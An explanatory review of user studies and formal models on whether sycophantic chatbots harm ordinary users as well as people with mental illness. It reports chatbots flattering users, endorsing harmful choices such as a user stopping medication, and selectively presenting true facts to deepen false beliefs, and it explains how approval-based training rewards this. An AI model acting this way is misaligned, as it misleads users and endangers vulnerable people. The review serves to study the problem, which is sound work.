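# Do sycophantic chatbots harm ordinary users as well as people with mental illness? Evidence from user studies

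## What sycophancy is, who counts as vulnerable, and what would count as harm

A sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with, flatter or affirm the user more than the facts or the situation warrant. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce plausible replies. Hundreds of millions of people use them, often for advice about their health, work and relationships. Concern about sycophancy grew in 2025, when journalists and psychiatrists described users who had become delusional or suicidal during long exchanges with a chatbot. Those reports suggested a danger to people who were already unwell. Some researchers who later ran experiments on the general public concluded that the danger is much wider.

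In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and a chatbot that answers "You did what's right for you". The reply literally contradicts the user but still affirms them. Cheng and colleagues call this social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, views or self-image. Factual sycophancy is agreement with a false statement that anyone could check, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Researchers can score factual sycophancy with an answer key, but there is no key for a quarrel between sisters, so they have to use another standard, such as what most people would have said.

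A chatbot that agrees with a correct statement is being accurate, so agreement alone is not a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore grade replies in two steps. They first label the user's claim (valid, refuted, contested, impossible to verify and so on), then rate the reply on a range from strong challenge to explicit validation. They count a reply as sycophantic only if it fails to challenge a claim that called for correction. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), by contrast, the term means active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning, whether or not the user is right. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, counted five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature. Two experiments on "sycophantic AI" may thus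 have exposed people to rather different things.

How sycophancy looks to people is a separate matter, and Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, built a questionnaire to measure it. Across three samples, 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behaviour. Eight statements survived the statistical sifting, and they fall into three facets:

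| Facet | What readers rate |
|---|---|
| Uncritical Agreement | Supported the user's viewpoint; did not disagree; did not question assumptions |
| Obsequiousness | Flattered excessively; seemed eager to please; tried to get into the user's good graces |
| Excitement | Seemed enthusiastic about the conversation; seemed excited to engage |

In the second sample, readers rated chatbots for sycophancy on a five-point scale. Chatbots instructed to flatter and agree averaged 4.09, and those instructed to challenge the user averaged 2.70. Readers trusted a chatbot less when they found it more obsequious, and trusted it more when it seemed more excited. Uncritical agreement had almost no correlation with trust (−0.01). These readers were judging someone else's conversation, and it is unclear whether they would notice as much in their own.

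### Training on approval, and the April 2025 update

Part of the cause lies in how developers refine a model once it has learned from text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. A second program learns to predict their picks and turns the prediction into a score, the reward. The developers then adjust the model towards replies with a high reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model endorse users' false beliefs more often. For light training, and for a single prompt, their result comes to:

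change in rate of agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing replies − average reward of correcting replies)

Here p is the share of replies that agreed before this training, and β is the strength of the training. If raters tend to favour agreement and the reward reflects that preference, the term in brackets is positive and agreement rises. If the model almost never agreed with the falsehood before training, p(1 − p) is close to zero and agreement rises very little.

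Whether raters prefer agreeable replies depends on who they are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded tens of thousands of human judgments from three public datasets. In all three, raters more often preferred the more agreeable reply, by modest margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. For moral or interpersonal claims that were plainly wrong, voters on the open platform Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while annotators in a five-country project slightly preferred the less agreeable one. The explanation that people want flattery and models learned to supply it is therefore too simple, though under the formula above a modest preference is enough to start the drift.

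The best-known case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It completed the release on 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Combined with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It released the update because its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it.

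Users complained at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot said it had potential. CNN (2025) reported that another user wrote "I've stopped my meds and have undergone my own spiritual awakening journey", and the chatbot replied "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." Gerken reports in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* that OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

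Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, found that the restored version, from late March, was also one of the versions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. The person with the cereal cafe and the person off their medication were talking to the same model, and the late March version again became the default for a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

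### Who is supposed to be at risk

Sam Altman wrote that serious problems could arise for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". In an August 2025 post, quoted in TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT*, Altman also wrote that most users can keep reality and fiction apart but a small percentage cannot. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that "almost anyone can be susceptible". Their participants came away from a single exchange surer that they were in the right in a personal conflict.

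Both claims could be true, because Altman was writing about delusion and self-destructive behaviour, while Cheng and colleagues were writing about people's willingness to apologise.

Estimates of how many people are vulnerable also differ. OpenAI's safety team examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people. Clinicians told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the people most at risk were those prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5% to 15% of the population. The second estimate is higher because it includes everyone with that disposition, most of whom may never have a crisis, rather than only people whose messages showed signs of one.

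Much therefore depends on how a study decides who is vulnerable. In this report, a person is psychologically vulnerable if they have a psychiatric diagnosis or score high on a screening questionnaire for one. A diagnosis in a medical record is the most reliable criterion, but it misses everyone who has never seen a psychiatrist. Questionnaires reach those people but also include many who will never fall ill. For instance, a high score for psychosis risk means that someone reports early or mild psychotic symptoms, such as unusual suspicions, but it is not a diagnosis. Some researchers ask participants whether they have ever had a mental illness, which relies on their memory and honesty. Others measure loneliness, which is not an illness and affects many healthy people.

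Vulnerability can also be temporary. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), a review of AI-associated delusions, lists sleep deprivation and drug use among the suggested risk factors, alongside lasting ones such as a family history of psychosis. (AI-associated delusions, which the press calls "AI psychosis", are delusions that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused them.) The review distinguishes between two possibilities: a chatbot might amplify an existing illness, or it might trigger new symptoms in someone previously healthy. These are difficult to tell apart afterwards, because an apparently healthy person may have had an undiagnosed illness. The claim that only vulnerable people come to harm is therefore testable only if researchers measure vulnerability beforehand. If they treat the delusion itself as proof that the person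 was vulnerable, no case could count against the claim.

### What researchers measure

Most experiments measure outcomes much milder than illness. For example, when someone who may have been unfair to a colleague discusses it with a chatbot, researchers can ask whether they believe they were right, how confident they are, and whether they intend to apologise. Researchers can also observe behaviour, such as whether the person apologises or, in another setting, how they bet real money. Over weeks, they can track symptoms with a clinical questionnaire. Most studies measure beliefs and intentions because these are easy to record after ten minutes of chat, but people do not always do what they say they will. A change in belief is also not necessarily harmful, since a user who becomes more confident that they were right has become more accurate if the colleague was at fault.

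A change in a user may also have causes other than the chatbot. People who spend hours a day with a chatbot may differ from other people before they ever open it, and *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* notes that an existing psychiatric vulnerability may lead to the heavy use. Random assignment removes this problem because chance decides who gets which chatbot, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, including mental health. In a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, summarised in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the randomly assigned conditions had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent, but that association cannot show whether the chatbot made them lonely or lonely people sought out the chatbot. Many of the experiments are also preregistered, meaning that the researchers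 publicly filed their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data and could not pick a convenient analysis afterwards.

To compare results across different rating scales, researchers use an effect size. This report mostly uses d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In the ratings that Rehani and colleagues collected, the averages of 4.09 and 2.70 differ by 1.39 and the standard deviation is about 0.6, so d is about 2.3. This very large value measures how visibly the chatbots differed, not how much they affected their users.

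The size of an effect also depends on what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with. Suppose that 300 people who have each behaved badly towards a friend are randomly assigned, 100 to each group, to a sycophantic chatbot, a critical chatbot or no chatbot. They then rate how far they were in the right, from 1 to 7. The figures below are invented, with a standard deviation of 1.3 in every group.

| Group | Average rating | Sycophantic group's lead | d |
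|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic chatbot | 5.1 | | |
| Critical chatbot | 3.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| No chatbot | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

The sycophantic chatbot seems to do serious damage compared with the critical chatbot, but it has almost no effect compared with no chatbot. These people already thought they were right, and nearly all of the gap comes from the critical chatbot lowering their confidence. Both comparisons are valid, and which one fits depends on what the user would otherwise have done. The critical chatbot is the better comparison for a user who would have asked a blunt friend, whereas a user who would have brooded alone has lost very little.

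Real studies show the same pattern in milder form. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) summarises an experiment on political attitudes by Rathje and colleagues. Compared with the control condition, a sycophantic chatbot made views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and a disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. Comparing the two chatbots with each other instead would nearly double the apparent effect. It is hard to build a neutral chatbot for comparison, and Cheng and colleagues did not use one because people often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval. Some researchers use an unmodified chatbot instead. This comparison measures the effect of adding sycophancy to a product that may already be sycophantic.

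### Four possible answers

Most experiments use a general-population sample, recruited without regard to mental health, usually through an online panel. Some participants will have a mental illness. To learn whether illness matters, researchers have to test it as a moderator, a trait that makes an effect larger or smaller. They need to include people with and without mental illness in the same experiment and compare how much the chatbot changed each group. Comparing only the groups' final ratings is not enough, because people with depression, for example, may rate themselves differently whichever chatbot they use.

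Such a test could show that sycophancy affects both groups equally. The harm can still differ, because a small gain in confidence that leaves one person a little smug might lead another, who already half believes in a plot, to act on that belief. Sycophancy could also affect everyone but affect vulnerable people more, which would make it a general problem with one group at special risk.

Alternatively, the effect could exist only in vulnerable people, which an ordinary experiment would be bad at revealing. If one participant in ten is vulnerable and the chatbot shifts only their scores, by a full point, the sample average shifts by a tenth of a point. Researchers might miss that, or might attribute a slight effect to everybody.

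The remaining possibility is that the groups suffer different kinds of harm, for instance stubbornness in quarrels among most users and delusions among a few. No single rating scale could then show whether both groups are harmed, and we could infer nothing about psychosis from a finding that diagnosis makes no difference to people's willingness to apologise. Experiments of the usual size would also be too small to study psychosis. At the rate in OpenAI's sample, a study with 800 participants would include, on average, only about 0.5 people with signs of psychosis or mania, whichever chatbot they had used.

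## Formal models: could a healthy, rational user be misled?

Delusions are too rare for researchers to observe one starting in an ordinary experiment, so some use mathematical models instead. They write rules for how a user forms beliefs and how a chatbot picks its replies, then calculate where a long conversation leads. They can test whether the process requires a mental illness by leaving illness out of the model and seeing whether false certainty still appears. Such a model cannot show how often people become deluded.

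### A conversation in four steps

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who is an ideal Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. The user has no bias, no wish to be right and no symptoms of mental illness. They assign a probability to a claim and change it when evidence comes in. The change is large if the evidence would be surprising were the claim false, and zero if the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false.

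The example is vaccine safety. In every simulation vaccines are in fact safe, and the user starts undecided, at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. The choice is random but follows current belief, so someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so in 70% of rounds.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts, say the result of a new study and a report of one child's reaction to a flu shot. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
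3. The chatbot reports one of them. In an impartial round it picks at random and reports truthfully. In a sycophantic round it gives whichever report most strengthens the opinion that the user has just voiced, even if the report is false.
4. The user updates, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial and the report is a fair sample of the facts.

An alarming report is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, so each one multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5. A user who starts at even odds becomes more than 99% confident of the danger after hearing 12 more alarming reports than reassuring ones. Chandra and colleagues treat 99% as the point at which someone might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination.

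The chatbot in the model supports whatever view the user has just voiced, rather than promoting one fixed belief. The spiral occurs because an alarming report makes the user a little more likely to voice alarm in the next round, which brings another alarming report.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, from a chatbot that never flatters to one that flatters in every round. They counted the users who at any point became 99% certain of the falsehood. With the impartial chatbot, less than 1% did, after an unlucky run of true but alarming facts. With the chatbot that always flattered, half did, and the other half became certain of the truth. These users get no information from the real world, so which belief they settle on depends largely on the opinion they happened to voice in the first few rounds.

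Even a chatbot that flattered in one round out of ten produced significantly more false certainty than the impartial one. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users too, but fewer than the flattering chatbot at every level, because the user's next message did not affect what it made up.

In the model, a user who is nearly certain of the falsehood voices it in almost every round. Impartial replies support it only 40% of the time, which moves the user back towards the truth, but flattering replies always support it. These settings imply that once more than about one reply in six is flattering, the user hears more support than opposition and, on average, moves further from the truth.

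Chandra and colleagues cite tests by Fanous and colleagues to put real chatbots well past that point, at roughly 50% to 70%. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, report that chatbots in the same tests abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases. Chatbots may therefore support falsehoods much less often than 50% to 70% of the time.

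### Why true statements and warnings are not enough

In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, preventing the chatbot from making things up made false certainty less common but did not eliminate it. The chatbot reported only true facts but still chose which one to mention. Such a chatbot could tell someone worried about vaccines about one genuine bad reaction after another and never mention how many children had none. With two facts to choose from, at least one points towards the falsehood 64% of the time, so a chatbot that always flatters can still give a convinced user more support than opposition. Support outweighs opposition once more than about five in twelve replies are flattering, compared with about one in six when the chatbot can make things up. False certainty still rose with sycophancy, and it was significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot even when the chatbot flattered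 in only one round out of ten.

The other remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues gave their user full knowledge of the chatbot's strategy except for how often it flatters, which the user has to work out during the conversation. If the replies match the user's opinions suspiciously often, the user discounts them and stays near 50% confidence. The warning greatly reduced false certainty. The trade news site PPC Land noted that the axis on the published chart runs to 60% for unsuspecting users but only 1.5% for informed ones. Informed users' rate of false certainty was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when the chatbot flattered in 10% to 50% of rounds. Above 50%, the rate declined because constant flattery is easy to detect.

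Combining the remedies did not remove the problem either. When the chatbot flattered in at least 20% of rounds, informed users still reached false certainty significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, even though every report was true. The truthful chatbot misled informed users more often than the one that invented things, probably because selected truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known result in economics: a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to gather can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

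The remaining danger to an informed user is small, however. A user who starts undecided and accurately understands where the evidence comes from will reach 99% certainty in a falsehood at most about one time in a hundred, because 99% certainty leaves a 1% chance of being wrong. This limit is an average over all the levels of sycophancy the user thought possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a slight increase matters when a billion people use chatbots. That is a fair point about public health, but the large effect in their paper occurs in a healthy user who reasons perfectly and whose only mistake is believing that the chatbot is impartial.

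Discounting works even better in the model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), where users who expect the right amount of flattery move towards the evidence on average. Real people may discount less reliably. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose delusions the New York Times described, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling. In several studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed the flattery grew sceptical, while others accepted or even liked it.

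Chandra and colleagues' finding that an ideal user can be misled does not quite show that ordinary users can be too, although they regard the ideal user as an upper limit on how well humans could resist. An ideal Bayesian who trusts a source takes full account of every report, whereas many people half-listen, forget, or stick to what they already thought. Such stubbornness is a flaw in reasoning, but it makes people harder for a sycophantic chatbot to sway.

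The simulated user also gets information about vaccines only from the chatbot, while most real users have doctors, relatives and newspapers. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) describes a later model that includes outside evidence, the user's own biases and the user's liking for flattery. In that model, the user's belief can settle in either a delusional or an objective state, and strong enough outside evidence can move it from the delusional state to the objective one. If this is right, isolation would itself be a risk for people with or without a diagnosis.

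### Examples that fit the guess

Batista and Griffiths explain the same danger as a problem of sampling. Suppose that a user has seen some data, d₀, and formed a hypothesis about what lies behind it. If the user then receives examples from the real world, the hypothesis that best predicts the world gains ground as they accumulate, and belief converges on the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead supplies an example, d₁, of the sort that would turn up if the user's hypothesis were correct. The user takes it for independent evidence and updates in the standard way:

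p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Here p(h | d₀) is the probability the user gave to a hypothesis h before seeing the new example, and p(d₁ | h) is the probability of that example if h is true. The update is circular because the example came from the hypothesis it now seems to confirm. Batista and Griffiths average the new belief over all the hypotheses users might have proposed and all the examples they might have received in return. The terms cancel, and the average is exactly p(h | d₀), the users' original belief.

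Suppose that 100 people face the same puzzle and 20 of them begin with the right idea. After each has a long conversation with a chatbot, about 20 still have the right idea and the rest each have a wrong one. All of them are more confident than before because they have seen their theories confirmed again and again, but as a group they have learned nothing. This can happen without any wishful thinking if users mistakenly assume that the examples they see are a fair sample.

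### The number game

To test this on people, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 adults through Prolific, an online panel, for a preregistered experiment. Each participant played a guessing game with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The game adapts a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The player learns that 2-4-6 follows a hidden rule for sets of three numbers. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers are even, though a natural guess is "numbers that increase by 2".

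There were three rounds. In each one the participant saw a set of numbers, stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first, and the chatbot supplied the sets for the other two rounds. Five groups played with chatbots that had different instructions:

| Chatbot | How it chose the new sets | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random Sequence | From a fixed list of random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
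| Rule Disconfirming | To break the guess but obey the rule, such as 2-8-14 | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction about sets, but enthusiastic praise for the participant | 11.8% |
| Rule Confirming | To fit both the guess and the rule, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
| Default GPT | No instruction beyond running the game | 5.9% |

People who played with the unmodified chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as those who saw random sets. The gap of 23.6 percentage points is far larger than chance would explain, although Batista and Griffiths had not listed this comparison among their main hypotheses. The comparisons they had planned gave weaker results. With the confirming chatbot 8.4% of people found the rule, against 14.1% with the disconfirming one, but this difference was not statistically significant. The difference between the unmodified and disconfirming chatbots was barely significant.

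Oddly, deliberate contradiction helped less than random numbers did. This may be because 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but not "increases by equal steps", whereas random even numbers rule out several wrong guesses at once.

Confidence changed as the analysis predicts. Between the first and last rounds, it rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 with the unmodified one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with random sets. The effect sizes are large, with d = 1.04 for the confirming chatbot against the disconfirming one and d = 1.92 for the unmodified chatbot against random sets.

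These values depend heavily on the comparison condition. The unmodified chatbot barely raised confidence (d = 0.24 from the first round to the last), and nearly all of the gap comes from people who saw surprising numbers and realised they had been wrong. In this game, the chatbot harmed participants mainly by not correcting them, which still matters because most of them were wrong and should have become less confident.

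In the random group, 16.1% of participants dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, perhaps because the game was more frustrating with random sets. Even if everyone who dropped out would have failed, the discovery rate with random sets would fall only to about 25%, still well above the rates in the other groups.

It is less clear whether the unmodified chatbot was being sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths suggest that training on human approval may have taught it to confirm guesses, or that it may have treated a guess as a request for supporting examples or just continued a pattern. For example, 8-10-12 is an obvious continuation of 2-4-6, whatever the player thinks. The chatbot instructed to flatter did no worse than the unmodified one, so the choice of examples probably mattered more than the praise.

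The participants were a sample of the general population, and a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot left most of them confident in a wrong answer. But the rule didn't matter to them, and they had no reason to think about it afterwards. Batista and Griffiths note that prior beliefs about politics or personal life are stronger and may be harder to shift. They did not compare participants by mental health, so the experiment cannot show whether a psychologically vulnerable person would have fared worse.

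### Two ways of being vulnerable

The same arithmetic shows how vulnerability could matter. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that colleagues are plotting to have them sacked. The user mentions this suspicion to a chatbot, the chatbot agrees, and the user doubles the odds. Doubling would be correct if the chatbot agreed twice as often with true suspicions as with false ones. If it agrees with everything, its agreement carries no information and the odds should stay at 1 to 9. The figures below are invented.

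| Agreements so far | Starts at 10%, doubles the odds | Starts at 50%, doubles the odds | Starts at 10%, raises the odds by a fifth | Starts at 10%, ignores agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 67% | 12% | 10% |
| 2 | 31% | 80% | 14% | 10% |
| 3 | 47% | 89% | 16% | 10% |
| 4 | 64% | 94% | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 78% | 97% | 22% | 10% |

After the chatbot has agreed five times, the doubtful user's odds have doubled five times, from 1:9 to 32:9, so their belief in a plot has risen from 10% to 78%. The belief of the user who began at 50% has risen to 97%. A user who knows that the chatbot agrees with everything doesn't change their estimate, whether it began at 10% or 50%.

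A person can thus be vulnerable because they start closer to the false belief, as someone with paranoid thoughts may, or because they give agreement too much weight. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, similarly describe belief change as a balance between how strongly a person holds their existing beliefs and how reliable they think the chatbot is. They suggest that raised dopamine activity, from medication or other causes, may make people give the chatbot's statements more weight. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, note that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on very little evidence, which may mean that they give too much weight to new information.

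Healthy people can also give too much weight to a chatbot's agreement. Dohnány and colleagues cite evidence that users typically underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are. Morrin and colleagues propose that a warm manner and a memory of past conversations make a chatbot seem more reliable to users generally. If so, the weight users give its agreement depends partly on product design. No one has yet tested these proposals directly, but they make it unlikely that a diagnosis alone determines who gives agreement too much weight.

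Starting out sceptical protects a user less than one might expect. If each agreement doubles the odds a user gives an idea, the user who starts at 10% needs only about three more agreements to catch up with the one who starts at 50%. Someone who starts at one in a million reaches even odds after 20. Few people behave like this, presumably because they do not count a chatbot's twentieth agreement as new evidence. They are right not to, since in the real delusional conversations analysed in *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did more to sustain the delusion than its mirroring of the user did.

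After one agreement in this example, the user who started at 50% has moved by 17 percentage points and the one who started at 10% by only 8. After five, the user who started at 10% has moved more, by 68 points compared with 47. An experiment that compares changes in belief between healthy and vulnerable participants could therefore find that vulnerable people are affected more, or less, depending only on how long the conversation lasts.

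### Simulated paranoia

Dohnány and colleagues used language models instead of equations. They had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini talk to each other, one playing a user and the other a chatbot. The simulated users had varying degrees of paranoia. The chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to openly supportive of paranoid ideas, which represented habits a chatbot might develop over a long history with a user. Every conversation lasted ten turns and began with the user saying that their team had gone to lunch without them and that it felt intentional. A third copy of the model rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

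Across 300 conversations, paranoia spread in both directions between user and chatbot. The more paranoid a chatbot message was, the more paranoid the user's next message tended to be (a coefficient of 0.374, where zero would mean no link). The user's influence on the chatbot was somewhat stronger, at 0.450. Both figures allow for how paranoid each side had already been.

The figure for the chatbot is more trustworthy than the figure for the user. The chatbot figure describes a real language model, although one with an assigned persona, and is reasonable evidence that such a model becomes more paranoid in reply to a paranoid user. The user figure describes how GPT-4o-mini plays a worried employee. A language model continues the conversation it is given, so it may well take up its partner's tone whether or not a person would. A real employee might have closed the app, asked a colleague about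 the lunch or found the chatbot ridiculous. The same model also played both speakers and rated their paranoia, which is a further reason for doubt because the ratings may rely on the same notion of paranoia as the dialogue.

Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users reveal little about how people think, and they present the result as groundwork for controlled tests. They expect the greatest risk among people who are already vulnerable, with subtler effects in the general population. The simulation cannot settle whether they are right, because its users were language models, some instructed to act paranoid, rather than people with and without mental illness.

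## Experiments with a single conversation: personal conflicts, politics and self-image

Researchers have also had real people talk to sycophantic chatbots and then answer questions. Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments of this kind with 2,405 Americans and published the results in *Science* in March 2026. In each, participants considered a quarrel, either imagined or their own, and a chatbot gave an opinion on whether they were at fault. The researchers also measured how often ordinary chatbots take the user's side.

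### How often chatbots side with the user

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models on three sets of texts. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other users judge whether they were in the wrong. In every case, the verdict was that the poster was in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 sentences in which people mentioned doing or planning something questionable, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

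For the forum posts, each model classified the writer as in the wrong or not. For the other two sets, the models gave open-ended replies, and GPT-4o labelled each reply as explicitly endorsing the user's action, explicitly declining to endorse it, or taking no clear position.

Among replies to the advice requests that took a clear position, the models endorsed the user about 87% of the time on average, with rates from 77% to 94%. Human advisers, who were newspaper columnists and the writers of top-voted Reddit comments, did so 39% of the time. On the forum posts, the models cleared the writer of blame in 51% of cases. When one writer found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch, GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". On the questionable actions, the average endorsement rate was 47%, with rates from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek.

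The models were more than twice as likely as people to endorse the user. The published summary of these results describes chatbots as affirming users "49% more often than humans", and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives the figure as "49 percent more likely than a human". The 49% is a difference in percentage points. Read literally, the magazine's wording would put the models at about 58% on the advice requests, which is 49% more than the human rate of 39%.

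Other features of the method make the gap look larger. The human rate on the forum posts is zero only because Cheng and colleagues selected posts whose writers the forum had condemned. The rates for advice also exclude replies without a clear position, which made up 57% to 86% of replies from the models, depending on the model, and 68% of replies from people. According to the counts in their preprint, GPT-4o explicitly endorsed the user in 19% of all its replies to advice requests and GPT-5 in 39%, compared with 12% for people. Two smaller models, Qwen and Mistral-7B, did so about as often as people. Most replies simply answered the question. Cheng and colleagues regard some of these as implicit endorsement, and when they included these, the models still endorsed users much more often than people did.

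The tests ran between March and August 2025, so newer models may behave differently. The results show that models widely used that year tended to side with the user more often than human advisers did.

### Imagined quarrels and real ones

In the first experiment, 804 people each imagined being in one of four disputes adapted from the Reddit forum. In one, a man spending Christmas at his brother's house tells his parents that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, finds out and cries for the rest of the holiday. Forum users had judged the man to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had responded that he was not.

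Half of the participants read a sycophantic reply, which said that the man had handled things as cautiously as possible and should not feel guilty. The other half read a critical reply, which called the timing inconsiderate. GPT-4o wrote both, basing the critical one on the Reddit users' arguments. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how far they had been in the right and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. Cheng and colleagues averaged the last three ratings to measure willingness to repair the relationship.

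The experiment also compared replies in a neutral tone with replies that sounded like a close friend, with openings such as "Hey there". In the second experiment, 801 people read the neutral replies, and the researchers told some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Neither tone nor supposed authorship significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, although participants rated the supposed human's integrity about a point higher than the AI's. Low trust in a chatbot may therefore offer little protection against its flattery.

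The third experiment used people's own quarrels. Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people and kept those who had experienced something "very similar" to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party or going to an ex's art show without telling a partner. After excluding people who failed an attention check, they had 800 participants. Each discussed the quarrel with a GPT-4o chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the sycophantic version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the critical version to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They told both versions to be polite and empathetic, and not to suggest an apology unless the user asked about one.

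The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were with the sycophantic reply or chatbot than with the critical one. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
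|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Would use it again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |
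| Trust in its competence | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |

None of the intervals includes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for any of these differences. In the live chat, people's average rating of being in the right was about 4.2 with the critical chatbot and 5.2 with the sycophantic one, which Cheng and colleagues describe as an increase of 25%. Willingness to repair was about 4.9 with the critical chatbot and 4.4 with the sycophantic one, a drop of 10%. The intervals and group sizes imply a moderate effect on feeling in the right (d of roughly 0.6) and a small effect on willingness to repair (d of roughly 0.25).

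The effects on people's own quarrels were at most about half as large as those on the first set of imagined ones. This is unsurprising, because someone who imagines being the husband at Christmas knows only one paragraph about the family, and a confident reply supplies most of the information they have. Some participants may also have repeated the verdict they had just read because it seemed to be the expected answer. People who have upset their own sister know her and remember what happened, and they have often settled on a view long before the experiment. The live chat is therefore the better guide to ordinary use, but it covered only minor quarrels, to avoid distressing anyone. It is unclear whether a chatbot would have more or less influence over someone considering a divorce.

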